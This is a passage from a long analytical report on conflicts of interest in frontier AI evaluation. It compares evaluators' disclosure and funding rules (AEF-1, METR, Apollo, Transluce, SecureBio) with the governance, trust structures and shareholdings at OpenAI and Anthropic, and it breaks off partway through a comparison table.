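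That post opens with an invented example in which a brother and sister start an AI company and their father considers investing. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the family company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave up. He also worries whether the company will invite him back. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claimed that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

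He is right about the prompts. But section 2.4 also has its general sentence about potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the company under test is obviously such a conflict, so an honest evaluator who read that sentence would have to disclose it. The disagreement is therefore about how much a general duty achieves when the specific questions don't cover the case. It probably achieves less than the Forum would like, because a direct question is harder to pass over.

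**Past and future jobs.** Because of the word "simultaneously", item 5 covers only current work for the developer. The truthful answer is "No" for someone who resigned from the developer last week, finished a consulting contract for it last month, or has a job offer from it. METR, one of the best-known evaluation organizations, recorded "No" in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic although one evaluator was in talks about a job there.

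Bak-Coleman compared item 5 with the rules of academic journals. The journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant if the author held it in the 48 months before submitting the paper. A rule like this would be much milder than a cooling-off period, because a recent employee would have to declare her old job but could still work on the evaluation. The Forum could therefore add a look-back period and a question about job talks without losing any evaluators. That would address the most natural defence of AEF-1, which is that the field is tiny and developers have employed many of the people who know how to test these models.

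Section 2.2 covers only control by the developer under assessment, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaching the clause. OpenAI, for example, could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa. This looks like an oversight, because item 5 does mention competitors. The EU's rule for the bodies that check high-risk AI systems also requires independence from competitors.

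AEF-1 still requires disclosure of a competitor's stake, which would cover an OpenAI assessor in which Anthropic invested, if Anthropic has kept its shares. Bak-Coleman acknowledged this, and also that an investment doesn't show control. As an alternative, he cited the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together. They count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators don't usually vote, but they could easily adopt a similar rule that lets a conflicted person explain how a test works but not help write the conclusions.

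**Relatives and friends.** The standard's rule on family shares covers only those held by an evaluator's spouse or equivalent and dependents. It leaves out shares held by a brother, parent, housemate or close friend. The Forum could reasonably defend some limit, because an evaluator normally knows what her husband owns but may not know what her brother owns, and he is entitled not to tell her. That doesn't justify leaving out shares she already knows about, which are the only ones that could influence her. A question limited to close relatives' known holdings would cover those shares without making her investigate.

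Bak-Coleman also objected that AEF-1 can't deal with a developer's power to withhold future access. This is true, but mainly because evaluators can't write a rule that binds developers, not because AEF-1 was badly drafted. Disclosing this power wouldn't help much, because the disclosure would be the same in every report on an unreleased model.

**Donors.** Bak-Coleman objected that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in developers. The general sentence in section 2.4 is weakest here. An individual knows about her own job talks, but an evaluator might have to ask its donors what they own, and it has good reason not to annoy them. Without a specific question about donors' stakes, an evaluator could easily conclude that a donor's portfolio isn't "relevant to the evaluation".

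Bak-Coleman also complained that the standard doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. He said nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI, and around a third are to its authors' own work. He pointed out that the medical journal editors' policy takes about a page. Overlooking the conflict-of-interest literature matters because look-back periods and competitors' interests are standard in it, and the Forum's drafters would have come across them there.

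### The Forum's September 2026 letter

The Forum had in fact gone further before these posts appeared. After several heads of AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, it published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. Transluce's website puts the number of signatories at more than 200. The letter asks for embedded evaluators that keep full editorial control and that disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. At a minimum, an embedded evaluation organisation should

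- not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models,
- have no other significant commercial business with them, and
- accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The first condition refers to frontier companies in general, so an evaluator owned by the developer's rival would fail it. A rival could probably hold 5% of the evaluator's shares without a board seat, since it would neither own nor govern the evaluator. The second condition is a version of the post-Enron separation rule, but it may be stricter. The American ban applies client by client, whereas the letter can be read as ruling out significant other business with any frontier company. The letter gives no numerical threshold for "significant".

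The letter also asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. This would only slightly reduce the influence developers have over evaluators by controlling access. If three organisations examine the same model and one report is noticeably gentler than the others, readers can ask why, but the developer could still decline to invite the harshest of the three the next year.

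All of this concerns organisations. The letter has no specific rule for individuals who used to work for the developer or are about to, so only its general request to disclose and mitigate conflicts covers them. The letter is an appeal to companies and contains no checklist for evaluators.

### Refusing the fee or charging the market price

METR is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it accepts no compensation for this kind of work. METR takes no funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its funding comes from other donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU.

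METR says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the research it thinks most promising and to setting standards for evidence about AI risk. It also says this funding is part of how it tries to keep its research accurate. METR promises to mitigate any remaining conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its separate conflict-of-interest policy gives the details.

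METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which developers normally bill by the token, a small unit of text. It describes the free tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for evaluations are hard to object to, because a developer that wants outside testing should not charge the tester for it, but those for METR's own research and engineering are closer to a gift. If an evaluator would otherwise spend $1 million a year on AI models to help its programmers write code, a developer that ended the free supply would in effect cut the evaluator's annual budget by $1 million, even though it had never given the evaluator any money. METR discloses the tokens, but its public account of its funding doesn't state what they are worth.

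The donation rule, as METR words it for prospective donors, also has a gap: it concerns developers' employees, so it wouldn't by itself stop a donation from a former employee who left with stock, or from someone who owns a large block of a developer's shares but never worked there. METR names many of its funders, which is more than AEF-1's checklist would prompt it to do, but readers have to find out for themselves what those funders own.

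Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of fees. Apollo, which also evaluates models for developers, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It published four rules from its internal policy:

- It takes no work for which the pay depends on the outcome.
- It accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments, outside the evaluation contract, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
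- It recuses from an evaluation any individual "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation.
- It takes no work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo supports charging developers market fees because it wants AI evaluation to grow into something like a larger, well-established industry and thinks evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. It presents these fees as the right arrangement only until the field reaches a state where "other mechanisms" look promising.

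There is a decent argument for accepting fees but refusing grants. A client that pays a normal price for a service is owed only that service. With a gift, it is unclear what the recipient owes in return, which is presumably why Apollo refuses grants from the same companies whose fees it accepts. Fees also grow with the amount of testing developers need, while donations depend on what donors want to fund. But an evaluator that earns one fee hopes for another, and Apollo's first rule covers contingent pay, not renewal. "Fair market value" is also hard to check when only a handful of companies buy the service. If one of them pays $3 million for an evaluation, outsiders have few other sales to compare it with, and a generous price could work as a reward.

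Apollo's second rule covers expected future evaluations, which most of the legal rules don't. It bars Apollo from accepting an investment now from a developer it expects to evaluate next year. But the rule covers only grants and investments, and nothing in the four published rules would prevent Apollo from selling the developer consulting under a separate contract. The Forum's letter would prohibit an embedded evaluator from doing that if the business were significant.

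Neither policy removes the need for access. METR has given up the fee and still needs the next invitation, while Apollo needs both.

### Other evaluators

Transluce's policy falls between these two. The policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows Transluce to take money from AI developers and their employees, including as payment for evaluations or products, as long as no funder gets editorial control or can put a subject off limits. Transluce must disclose whether an evaluation was paid and require the developer to do the same. As of that date, it had done no paid evaluations. It may also accept compute credits and other in-kind resources but must disclose them in the research that uses them.

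The policy also commits Transluce to publishing the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their staff each financial year. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. None came from the companies themselves. Under METR's rule, Transluce would have had to refuse all of these donations, which made up 38% of its revenue. Anthropic can't cancel its employees' donations to punish a critical report, so this money gives the company less influence over Transluce than a contract would. But donors who work at Anthropic may dislike funding criticism of it, and Transluce must know that. Publishing the figures at least lets readers judge the risk for themselves.

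A "developer employee" is someone who worked for a developer at the time of the donation, so the count excludes a person who resigned a few days before donating, even if all her wealth is still in the company's stock.

Transluce's rules for individuals are more specific than Apollo's. Employees, board members and supervised contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant for public accountability. Transluce must recuse anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, directly or through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent, but it doesn't set a threshold for "significant". For other conflicts, it takes steps such as recusal or extra scrutiny of the person's work. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees, which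 partly answers the objection about competitors. The disclosure rule doesn't cover donors who only own shares in a developer.

SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, follows AEF-1 and adds practices of its own. Most importantly, developers may not redact its results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio does withhold material that would be dangerous to publish, using a fixed set of refusal topics and consulting academics, civil society and governments. It also withholds protected intellectual property, and a developer could argue that an embarrassing detail is a trade secret. SecureBio therefore states whether a redaction materially affects the conclusions, so readers know when the missing part matters. It also keeps some of its test tasks private, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

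Commercial firms have begun to publish principles too. AIQA Global (2026), which rates how companies govern their use of AI, issued six "Chicago Principles" in May. The first is that assurance providers must be free of "commercial or governance entanglement" with the organisations they evaluate. Taken literally, that would forbid an assessor from charging the company it assesses, yet the press release mentions AIQA's first commercial client, a law firm. Presumably the rating fee doesn't count as entanglement, but then AIQA needs to define what does. Another principle calls for conflict-of-interest controls and independent oversight of the provider's methodology, but doesn't specify what either should involve. AIQA aims these principles at ordinary businesses that use AI, and they would need much more detail before anyone could apply them to testing frontier models.

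RAND, a US research institute whose work includes AI risk, has a conflict-of-interest procedure for its health research, a field with decades of practice in such rules. The procedure, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026), doesn't apply to AI evaluation, but federal regulations prescribe the standards behind it. Researchers disclose significant financial interests to the office of RAND's general counsel. That office decides whether an interest amounts to a conflict, draws up a plan for managing it with the researcher and her division, ensures that past work is reviewed where necessary, and reports conflicts to the agency funding the research. Unlike the AI evaluators' rules, RAND's procedure names who is responsible for these decisions. Transluce's policy requires staff to report conflicts to the organisation but doesn't specify who decides what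 happens next, and Apollo's published rules don't identify who "considers" a person to have a financial interest.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants and come under the civil-service rules on declaring private interests and taking outside jobs after they leave. The government wrote those rules for all civil servants, but they cover future jobs, which AEF-1's employment question leaves out.

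METR also lists the Institute among its funders and describes it as a partner. When their assessments agree, the agreement is therefore not between two unconnected bodies, although there is nothing improper about a government paying for independent research. METR's contract with the European AI Office creates a similar tie, since the Office supervises the companies whose models METR assesses. If that tie has any effect, it is more likely to make METR want to please regulators than developers.

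Canada's federal industry department, ISED, has published guidance called *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The department recognises that developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different interests and therefore different disclosure norms. Its recommendations include reporting uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error, and practising "selective disclosure", which means holding back details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. Selective disclosure is sensible for a test about pathogens, but it also gives an evaluator with a conflict of interest a respectable reason to leave something out. A note like SecureBio's on whether the omission affects the conclusions would be a useful addition.

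### Stricter proposals

Some proposals for auditing frontier developers borrow far more from accounting. Their premise is that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries. The protections they would add include public registers, cooling-off periods, limits on the non-audit services an auditor sells to its client, and limits on the share of revenue it gets from any one client.

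A limit on the share of revenue an evaluator can take from any one developer is hard to meet when it has few clients. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. An evaluator that worked for all six on equal terms would get about 17% of its fees from each, so it could not meet a 10% limit from those fees alone. Under that limit, the six could together supply at most 60% of its income, and the other 40% would have to come from donors, governments or clients that aren't frontier developers. An evaluator with only two developers as clients would need to find 80% elsewhere. A strict limit therefore pushes evaluators towards other sources of money, which somebody would have to check for stakes in developers.

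A one-year cooling-off period for people who come from a developer would keep evaluators from using them just when their knowledge of the developer's systems was freshest. One compromise is to let a recent employee work on other developers' models in the meantime. A public register is much less burdensome, but it would be useful only if it listed auditors' funders, owners and clients, which California's won't do.

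*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes writing protections into the contract between the developer and the evaluator. The contract would cover four areas: access, security, independence and conflicts, and legal protection for the evaluator. It could require evaluators to disclose relevant financial, professional or personal conflicts, as financial auditors must. That wording is broad enough to include talks about a future job or shares owned by an evaluator's brother. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility.

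The same paper discusses rotation, which means periodically replacing evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with the developer or fall under its influence. Rotation might also help with the problem of future access. If an evaluator knows from the start that its two-year term can't be renewed, it has much less to gain from a lenient report in the second year. But the field is small and not every evaluator can assess every risk, so a developer could run out of qualified replacements fairly quickly.

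### One employee under each set of rules

Suppose Hannah left an AI developer three months ago to join an evaluator, where she is now helping to assess her old employer's newest model. She sold her stock when she left, but she knows her brother owns shares in the company. Last week her former manager asked whether she would like to come back in a better job, and they are still discussing it.

On the AEF-1 checklist, the evaluator can truthfully answer that nobody on the team also works for the developer. Hannah's brother falls outside the checklist because he is neither her spouse nor her dependent, and the checklist has no question about job talks. Only the general duty to disclose potential conflicts applies to her. Readers will learn about all three ties if her employer takes that duty seriously, but about none if it only completes the checklist.

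Apollo's rule depends on whether Hannah has a "financial interest". A better-paid job she hopes to get arguably counts as one, and her brother's shares probably don't. Transluce would require her to report everything. If it decided that the job talks were a significant financial interest, she would have to recuse herself. Otherwise, Transluce would have to choose between recusal and closer supervision.

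| Rules | Left three months ago | Brother's shares | Job talks | Result for Hannah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Truthful answer is "No" | No specific question | No specific question | Can stay; general duty to disclose |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | General duty to disclose and mitigate | Same | Same | Can stay if the evaluator mitigates |
| METR's summary of its policy | Mitigate if possible, otherwise disclose | Same | Same | Depends on the mitigation chosen |
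| Apollo Research's published rules | No rule, since she sold her stock | Probably not her financial interest | Arguably a financial interest | Recusal if Apollo counts the job talks |
| Transluce | Must report | Must report; no automatic recusal | Must report; recusal if "significant" | Recusal or extra scrutiny |
| Contract terms in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Can stay, with all three ties disclosed |
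| A one-year cooling-off period | Barred for nine more months | Not covered | Not covered | Off the assessment |
| California's AB 1405, for covered audits from 2029 | Barred for nine more months if her old job involved the subject of the audit | Depends on whether it would impair her objectivity | Barred during the audit | Off the audit |

Small changes to the facts would alter these results. If the shares belonged to Hannah's husband, AEF-1 would call for disclosure, and Transluce would have to recuse her if the holding was significant. If she had kept her own stock, Apollo would have to recuse her too.

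Moving her to the assessment of a different developer would only partly solve the problem. Her brother's shares could still gain from a damning report on a rival, and her old manager might be pleased to read one. AEF-1's employment question covers competitors, but her answer would again be "No" unless she took the job back while staying on the team.

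## Protections inside AI companies

Before an outside evaluator sees a new model, the developer's own staff have usually decided which tests to run and what result would count as dangerous. They also decide whether to launch. A company can protect these decisions from its commercial interests by giving the most important ones to people with no stake in the outcome, or by having a separate team check everyone else's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried the first approach through unusual corporate structures. Researchers have proposed an internal audit function for the second.

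Both approaches rely on independent directors, but stock exchanges' definition of independence doesn't suit safety decisions well. Under the rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list, a director isn't independent if they worked for the company in the past three years or have a relationship that would interfere with their judgement. Owning shares doesn't by itself disqualify them. In theory, directors watch managers on the shareholders' behalf, so a shareholding should make them more vigilant. This makes sense for fraud or excessive pay, where shareholders are the victims, but much less sense for deciding whether to delay a profitable model to protect the public.

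### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It announced at the time that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the new company. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities' assets, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI made commitments about safety and control. Delaware's conditions include the following:

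- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
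- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The first condition is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty, but it would be hard to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that launching a model early serves that mission. If she also owns shares, others cannot easily tell whether the mission or her financial interest persuaded her.

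When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had nearly the same members. The requirement for two separate directors reduces this overlap only slightly, because six members of a Foundation board of eight could still sit on both boards. Those six would have to decide whether to remove themselves from the company's board for neglecting safety. The committee is a better protection because its chair has no seat on the company's board. Its membership also improved in September 2024, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Altman had been a member since OpenAI set up the committee that May, so he was helping to review his own launches.

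The Foundation itself held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. None of its directors can take that money for themselves, but the Foundation can give away more if the shares rise. A director who cares about the Foundation's grants therefore has a charitable reason to want a successful launch.

### Altman's outside investments

Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring gave him none. His conflicts come mainly from investments in companies that do or might do business with OpenAI, which have included the energy companies Helion and Oklo, the chip start-up Rain, and Reddit.

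OpenAI has sometimes handled such conflicts by keeping Altman out of the deal. When it announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Altman stepped down as Oklo's chair in April 2025, which made it easier for Oklo to negotiate with OpenAI.

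Recusal works reasonably well for a single contract but less well for safety decisions, because a company that sells electricity or chips to AI developers gains whenever those developers build larger models and release them sooner. Suppose Altman had to decide whether to pause a training run that used a great deal of power. A long pause could hurt Helion's prospects, but a rule about related deals wouldn't apply because the decision wouldn't involve a contract with Helion. He also can't recuse himself from every decision about how fast OpenAI grows and still be its chief executive.

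### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets people who are not allowed to own its shares choose most of its directors. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trust as an independent body of five financially disinterested members, who would gradually gain the power to select a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the design further in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and acknowledged that they had served as Anthropic's outside counsel on the arrangement.

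Outsiders couldn't check much of this, because Anthropic had not published the trust's full terms. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Far more became public on 26 October, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared. Companies file this document before selling shares to the public in the United States. Securities law makes them liable for false statements in it, so it is stronger evidence than a blog post. The filing confirms that the trust holds a special class of stock, with no economic rights, that generally lets it elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board.

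The trustees' pay follows the same principle. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, $425,000. Their pay may not depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they may not buy or hold its shares. These are among the clearest financial rules at any AI developer. They prevent conflicts of interest from shares and contingent pay, but a trustee who wants to keep a $400,000-a-year position still has some reason to avoid a fight that might end with the trust losing its power.

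On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees will vote through another special class of stock, with votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The old criticism of the trust was partly right, because although the trust has real power over the board, people with large financial interests in Anthropic can together override it.

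Just before the offering, Anthropic will issue a single share to a company that its seven co-founders run. This share will carry 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the share wasn't in the first draft of the filing and was added in a later amendment. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's.

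The best argument for the founders' share is that it protects Anthropic from investors who might push it to cut safety spending, because pension funds and hedge funds will not be able to outvote the founders. But the founders are among the largest individual shareholders, so the protection depends on their willingness to give up money when safety requires it.

Shah will also be an initial manager of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund's shares will be non-voting, according to thezvi. Shah can't own Anthropic stock but will help manage a fund that does. He gains nothing personally if the price rises, so this is closer to a conflict of obligation than a conflict of interest, but it weakens the idea that the trust's chair has no reason to think about the share price.

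### What Anthropic's directors own

The ban on shareholdings applies to the trustees but not to the directors they choose. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as the trust's nominee. Financial Express reports that a company he and his wife own bought Anthropic shares for $9,999,614, a purchase the filing discloses under related-party transactions (dealings between a company and its insiders or their families). Including his stock award, he has 176,050 shares.

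Narasimhan is also one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The other is Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million share purchase linked to Liddell, and says a donor-advised fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million in shares. Money in a donor-advised fund is already committed to charity, so Hastings would not profit personally if the shares rose, but he would have more to give away.

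Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for the offering. The values below use the midpoint, $74, and ignore taxes and the cost of exercising options.

| Person or group | Role | Stake in Anthropic | Value at $74 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees | Elect a majority of the board | None allowed | $0 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust's nominee; safety and risk committee | 176,050 shares | $13 million |
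| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | Proposed purchase linked to him | $3 million |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | 9,410 shares | $0.7 million, besides the fund's possible purchase |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-founder; responsible scaling officer | 243,383,850 shares | $18 billion |

These amounts may not matter much to people as rich as Narasimhan and Hastings. But Anthropic evidently thought that shares could compromise the trustees, who choose the directors, and shares seem no less likely to compromise directors who oversee risk. A new policy also gives every outside director $325,000 in stock each year from 2027. Anthropic could have paid the members of the safety and risk committee in cash instead, as it does the trustees.

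The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee.

Anthropic's investors create a conflict of interest that no recusal rule can address, because it affects the whole company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a major model for safety reasons and missed a target, it might lose funding as well as sales. Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but the cap doesn't limit how much Anthropic needs its partners' money.

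### The responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on testing models and deciding what safeguards they need. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief architect, held the post in November 2026, according to an NDTV report on his defense of the company's cuts to an outside assessment. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model had stayed below a dangerous level of capability.

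Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. This reduces how much McCandlish stands to gain personally, but he still has an interest in the share price because every rise gives him more to donate. Founders can also keep control over shares they give away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds.

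The advantage of giving the job to a founder such as McCandlish is that he would be very hard to intimidate. He has one of the seven votes in the founders' company, whereas an ordinary employee who blocked a launch would be defying the people who set her pay. But nobody can easily overrule him if he is too lenient. Anthropic could keep the advantage and reduce the risk by requiring a second signature from someone who owns no shares, such as a trustee with technical advisers. A second co-founder's signature adds little protection because both founders share the same interest.

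### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three companies has an outside trust or charity that elects its directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through special shares. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, and Legal 500 reports that a plan to preserve his control faces a challenge in a Delaware court. In 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. At each company, a safety committee could recommend that the controlling shareholders give up revenue but couldn't replace them if they refused.

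Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, assigns reviews to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Launch teams therefore answer to people outside the team, but the council's members also work for the company. Alphabet and Meta must also follow the securities rules that revealed Narasimhan's purchase. A listed American company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, senior executive, major shareholder or close relative of one has a material interest. These disclosures cover dealings with the company, so they wouldn't normally reveal a safety manager's shares in a supplier.

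California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied to all large developers since January 2026, whether or not they are publicly traded. Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how internal governance ensures that they follow those frameworks. They must also let staff who work on risk report dangers anonymously, and share these reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Officers or directors accused of wrongdoing in a report do not receive it. This is a legally binding recusal rule, but it covers only accusations, not financial interests.

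Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice, xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who does the checking, so internal audit could fill this role.

### How an internal audit function would work

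Internal auditors work inside a company but report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea for AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They noted that existing outside checks concentrate on particular model capabilities and safeguards, and found little evidence that these checks covered company-wide governance or a company's compliance with its own safety framework.

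The work would proceed roughly as follows:

1. A chief audit executive, who reports directly to the board, studies the company and ranks its risks.
2. She lists the teams, systems and decisions that someone could audit, and proposes a plan for the coming months.
3. The board approves the plan, so a manager can't quietly remove his own department from it.
4. Auditors interview staff and examine records, test results and systems.
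5. They report their findings to the board, which can order managers to fix the problems.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves and whether its safeguards block harmful answers. These audits give the most direct information about danger, but they are expensive, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. At the system level, auditors check controls such as who can reach an unreleased model and whether the company would notice a theft. Governance-level audits cover release decisions, escalation and overrides. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

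A governance-level audit would be the most useful for examining conflicts of interest. If an executive overruled a safety team's recommendation for a two-month delay, an auditor could establish who made the decision, what shares they owned, what reasons they recorded and whether the board knew. An outside evaluator who only tests the finished model would not learn these things.

**Staff and access.** A company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal chief with external specialists. Employees pose less risk of leaks but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination because the company can then give people different levels of access. The internal chief might read the most sensitive code while outside specialists see only test results. Without technical access, auditors would depend on summaries from the teams they are supposed to check.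 Gomez and colleagues also consider clean rooms, controlled environments for examining sensitive material, and access that expires after a set time.

The global standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, call for the board to approve the internal audit budget. This prevents a chief executive from punishing an unwelcome report by cutting the auditors' staff. The standards also presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if, within the previous 12 months, she was responsible for the activity she is auditing. An engineer who built a model's safeguards in March could not audit them until the following March, though she could audit something else.

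The board is the weakest point, because if founders dominate it, auditors can report every problem and nothing may change. An earlier analysis by Jonas Schuett, which Gomez and colleagues discuss, identified independence as a likely difficulty in founder-led companies. Sending reports to a committee of outside directors would help, particularly if those directors owned no shares. The auditors would also need to be paid in cash, so that they don't become shareholders themselves.

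The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq doesn't. An internal audit department may work mostly on accounts and ordinary business controls, so having one doesn't show that anyone audits safety decisions. The internal teams and board committee promised in the White House Accord could fill this gap.

### Whether safety staff should own shares

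AI companies commonly pay staff, including those who judge whether a model is safe, partly in shares. Equity makes up most of the target pay for Anthropic's top executives, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the company wants to align executives' incentives with long-term shareholder value. This alignment creates a conflict of interest when executives make safety decisions.

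The case against shares is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. Tests rarely prove that a model will cause a disaster. More often, someone has to decide whether a result is acceptable, such as a safeguard that fails 2% of the time. Suppose an evaluator has $4 million in stock, and a delay would lower the share price by 3%. Recommending the delay would cost her $120,000. The same fall would cost McCandlish about $540 million on paper. The evaluator may not notice that the money is influencing her. The company could avoid this by paying her the same amount in cash instead of stock.

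Defenders of shareholding reply that it is a minor source of bias compared with the rest of working at an AI company. An evaluator without shares still has a salary, a prestigious job and friends who believe that the company is good for the world. Making her sell her shares could also be very expensive for her. Someone who sold 10,000 shares to avoid a conflict in Anthropic's April 2026 sale for existing shareholders, at $25.90 a share, received $259,000. At the midpoint of the offering range, the same shares would be worth $740,000. If only safety staff had to sell, some good researchers would probably choose to work on making models more capable instead. Others would lose money they had planned to donate.

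Another argument for letting employees keep their shares is that an employee who calls for a delay may persuade her colleagues more easily if she will lose money alongside them. This is plausible inside the company, but it does little for the public, who can't tell whether a shareholder who approves a launch would have approved it without the shares.

The point about other biases is probably right, but it doesn't show that shares are harmless, and a company can remove shares much more easily than it can change someone's friends. The cost of banning shares is a more serious objection, and a good reason not to apply a ban to every safety researcher, since most have little say over a launch. It is much less convincing for the few people who approve risk assessments or release decisions. A company could pay them generously in cash, or have them sell their stock on a schedule fixed well in advance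 so they couldn't time sales around a release. Scheduled sales are more practical once a company is listed, because staff can sell on the open market after any initial restrictions expire.

Divestment is harder for founders, who can't quickly sell $18 billion in stock and may not want to give up control. A veto or second signature by someone without shares is more realistic. The EU's Code of Practice already treats incentives and independence that encourage unbiased risk assessment as signs of a healthy risk culture, but it has no provision against paying risk assessors in shares.

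### Binding rules, voluntary policies and absences

In the table, binding rules are those set by law, an agreement with a regulator, or the governing documents of a company or trust. Voluntary policies are those the company can change by itself. SB 53's duties on internal governance and anonymous reporting also bind all five developers.

| Developer | Binding rules | Voluntary policies | Absences |
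|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mission-only duty on safety; committee that can halt releases; committee chair off the company's board | Keeping Altman out of particular deals; EU Code of Practice | Full separation of the two boards; a way for Altman to recuse himself from decisions about growth |
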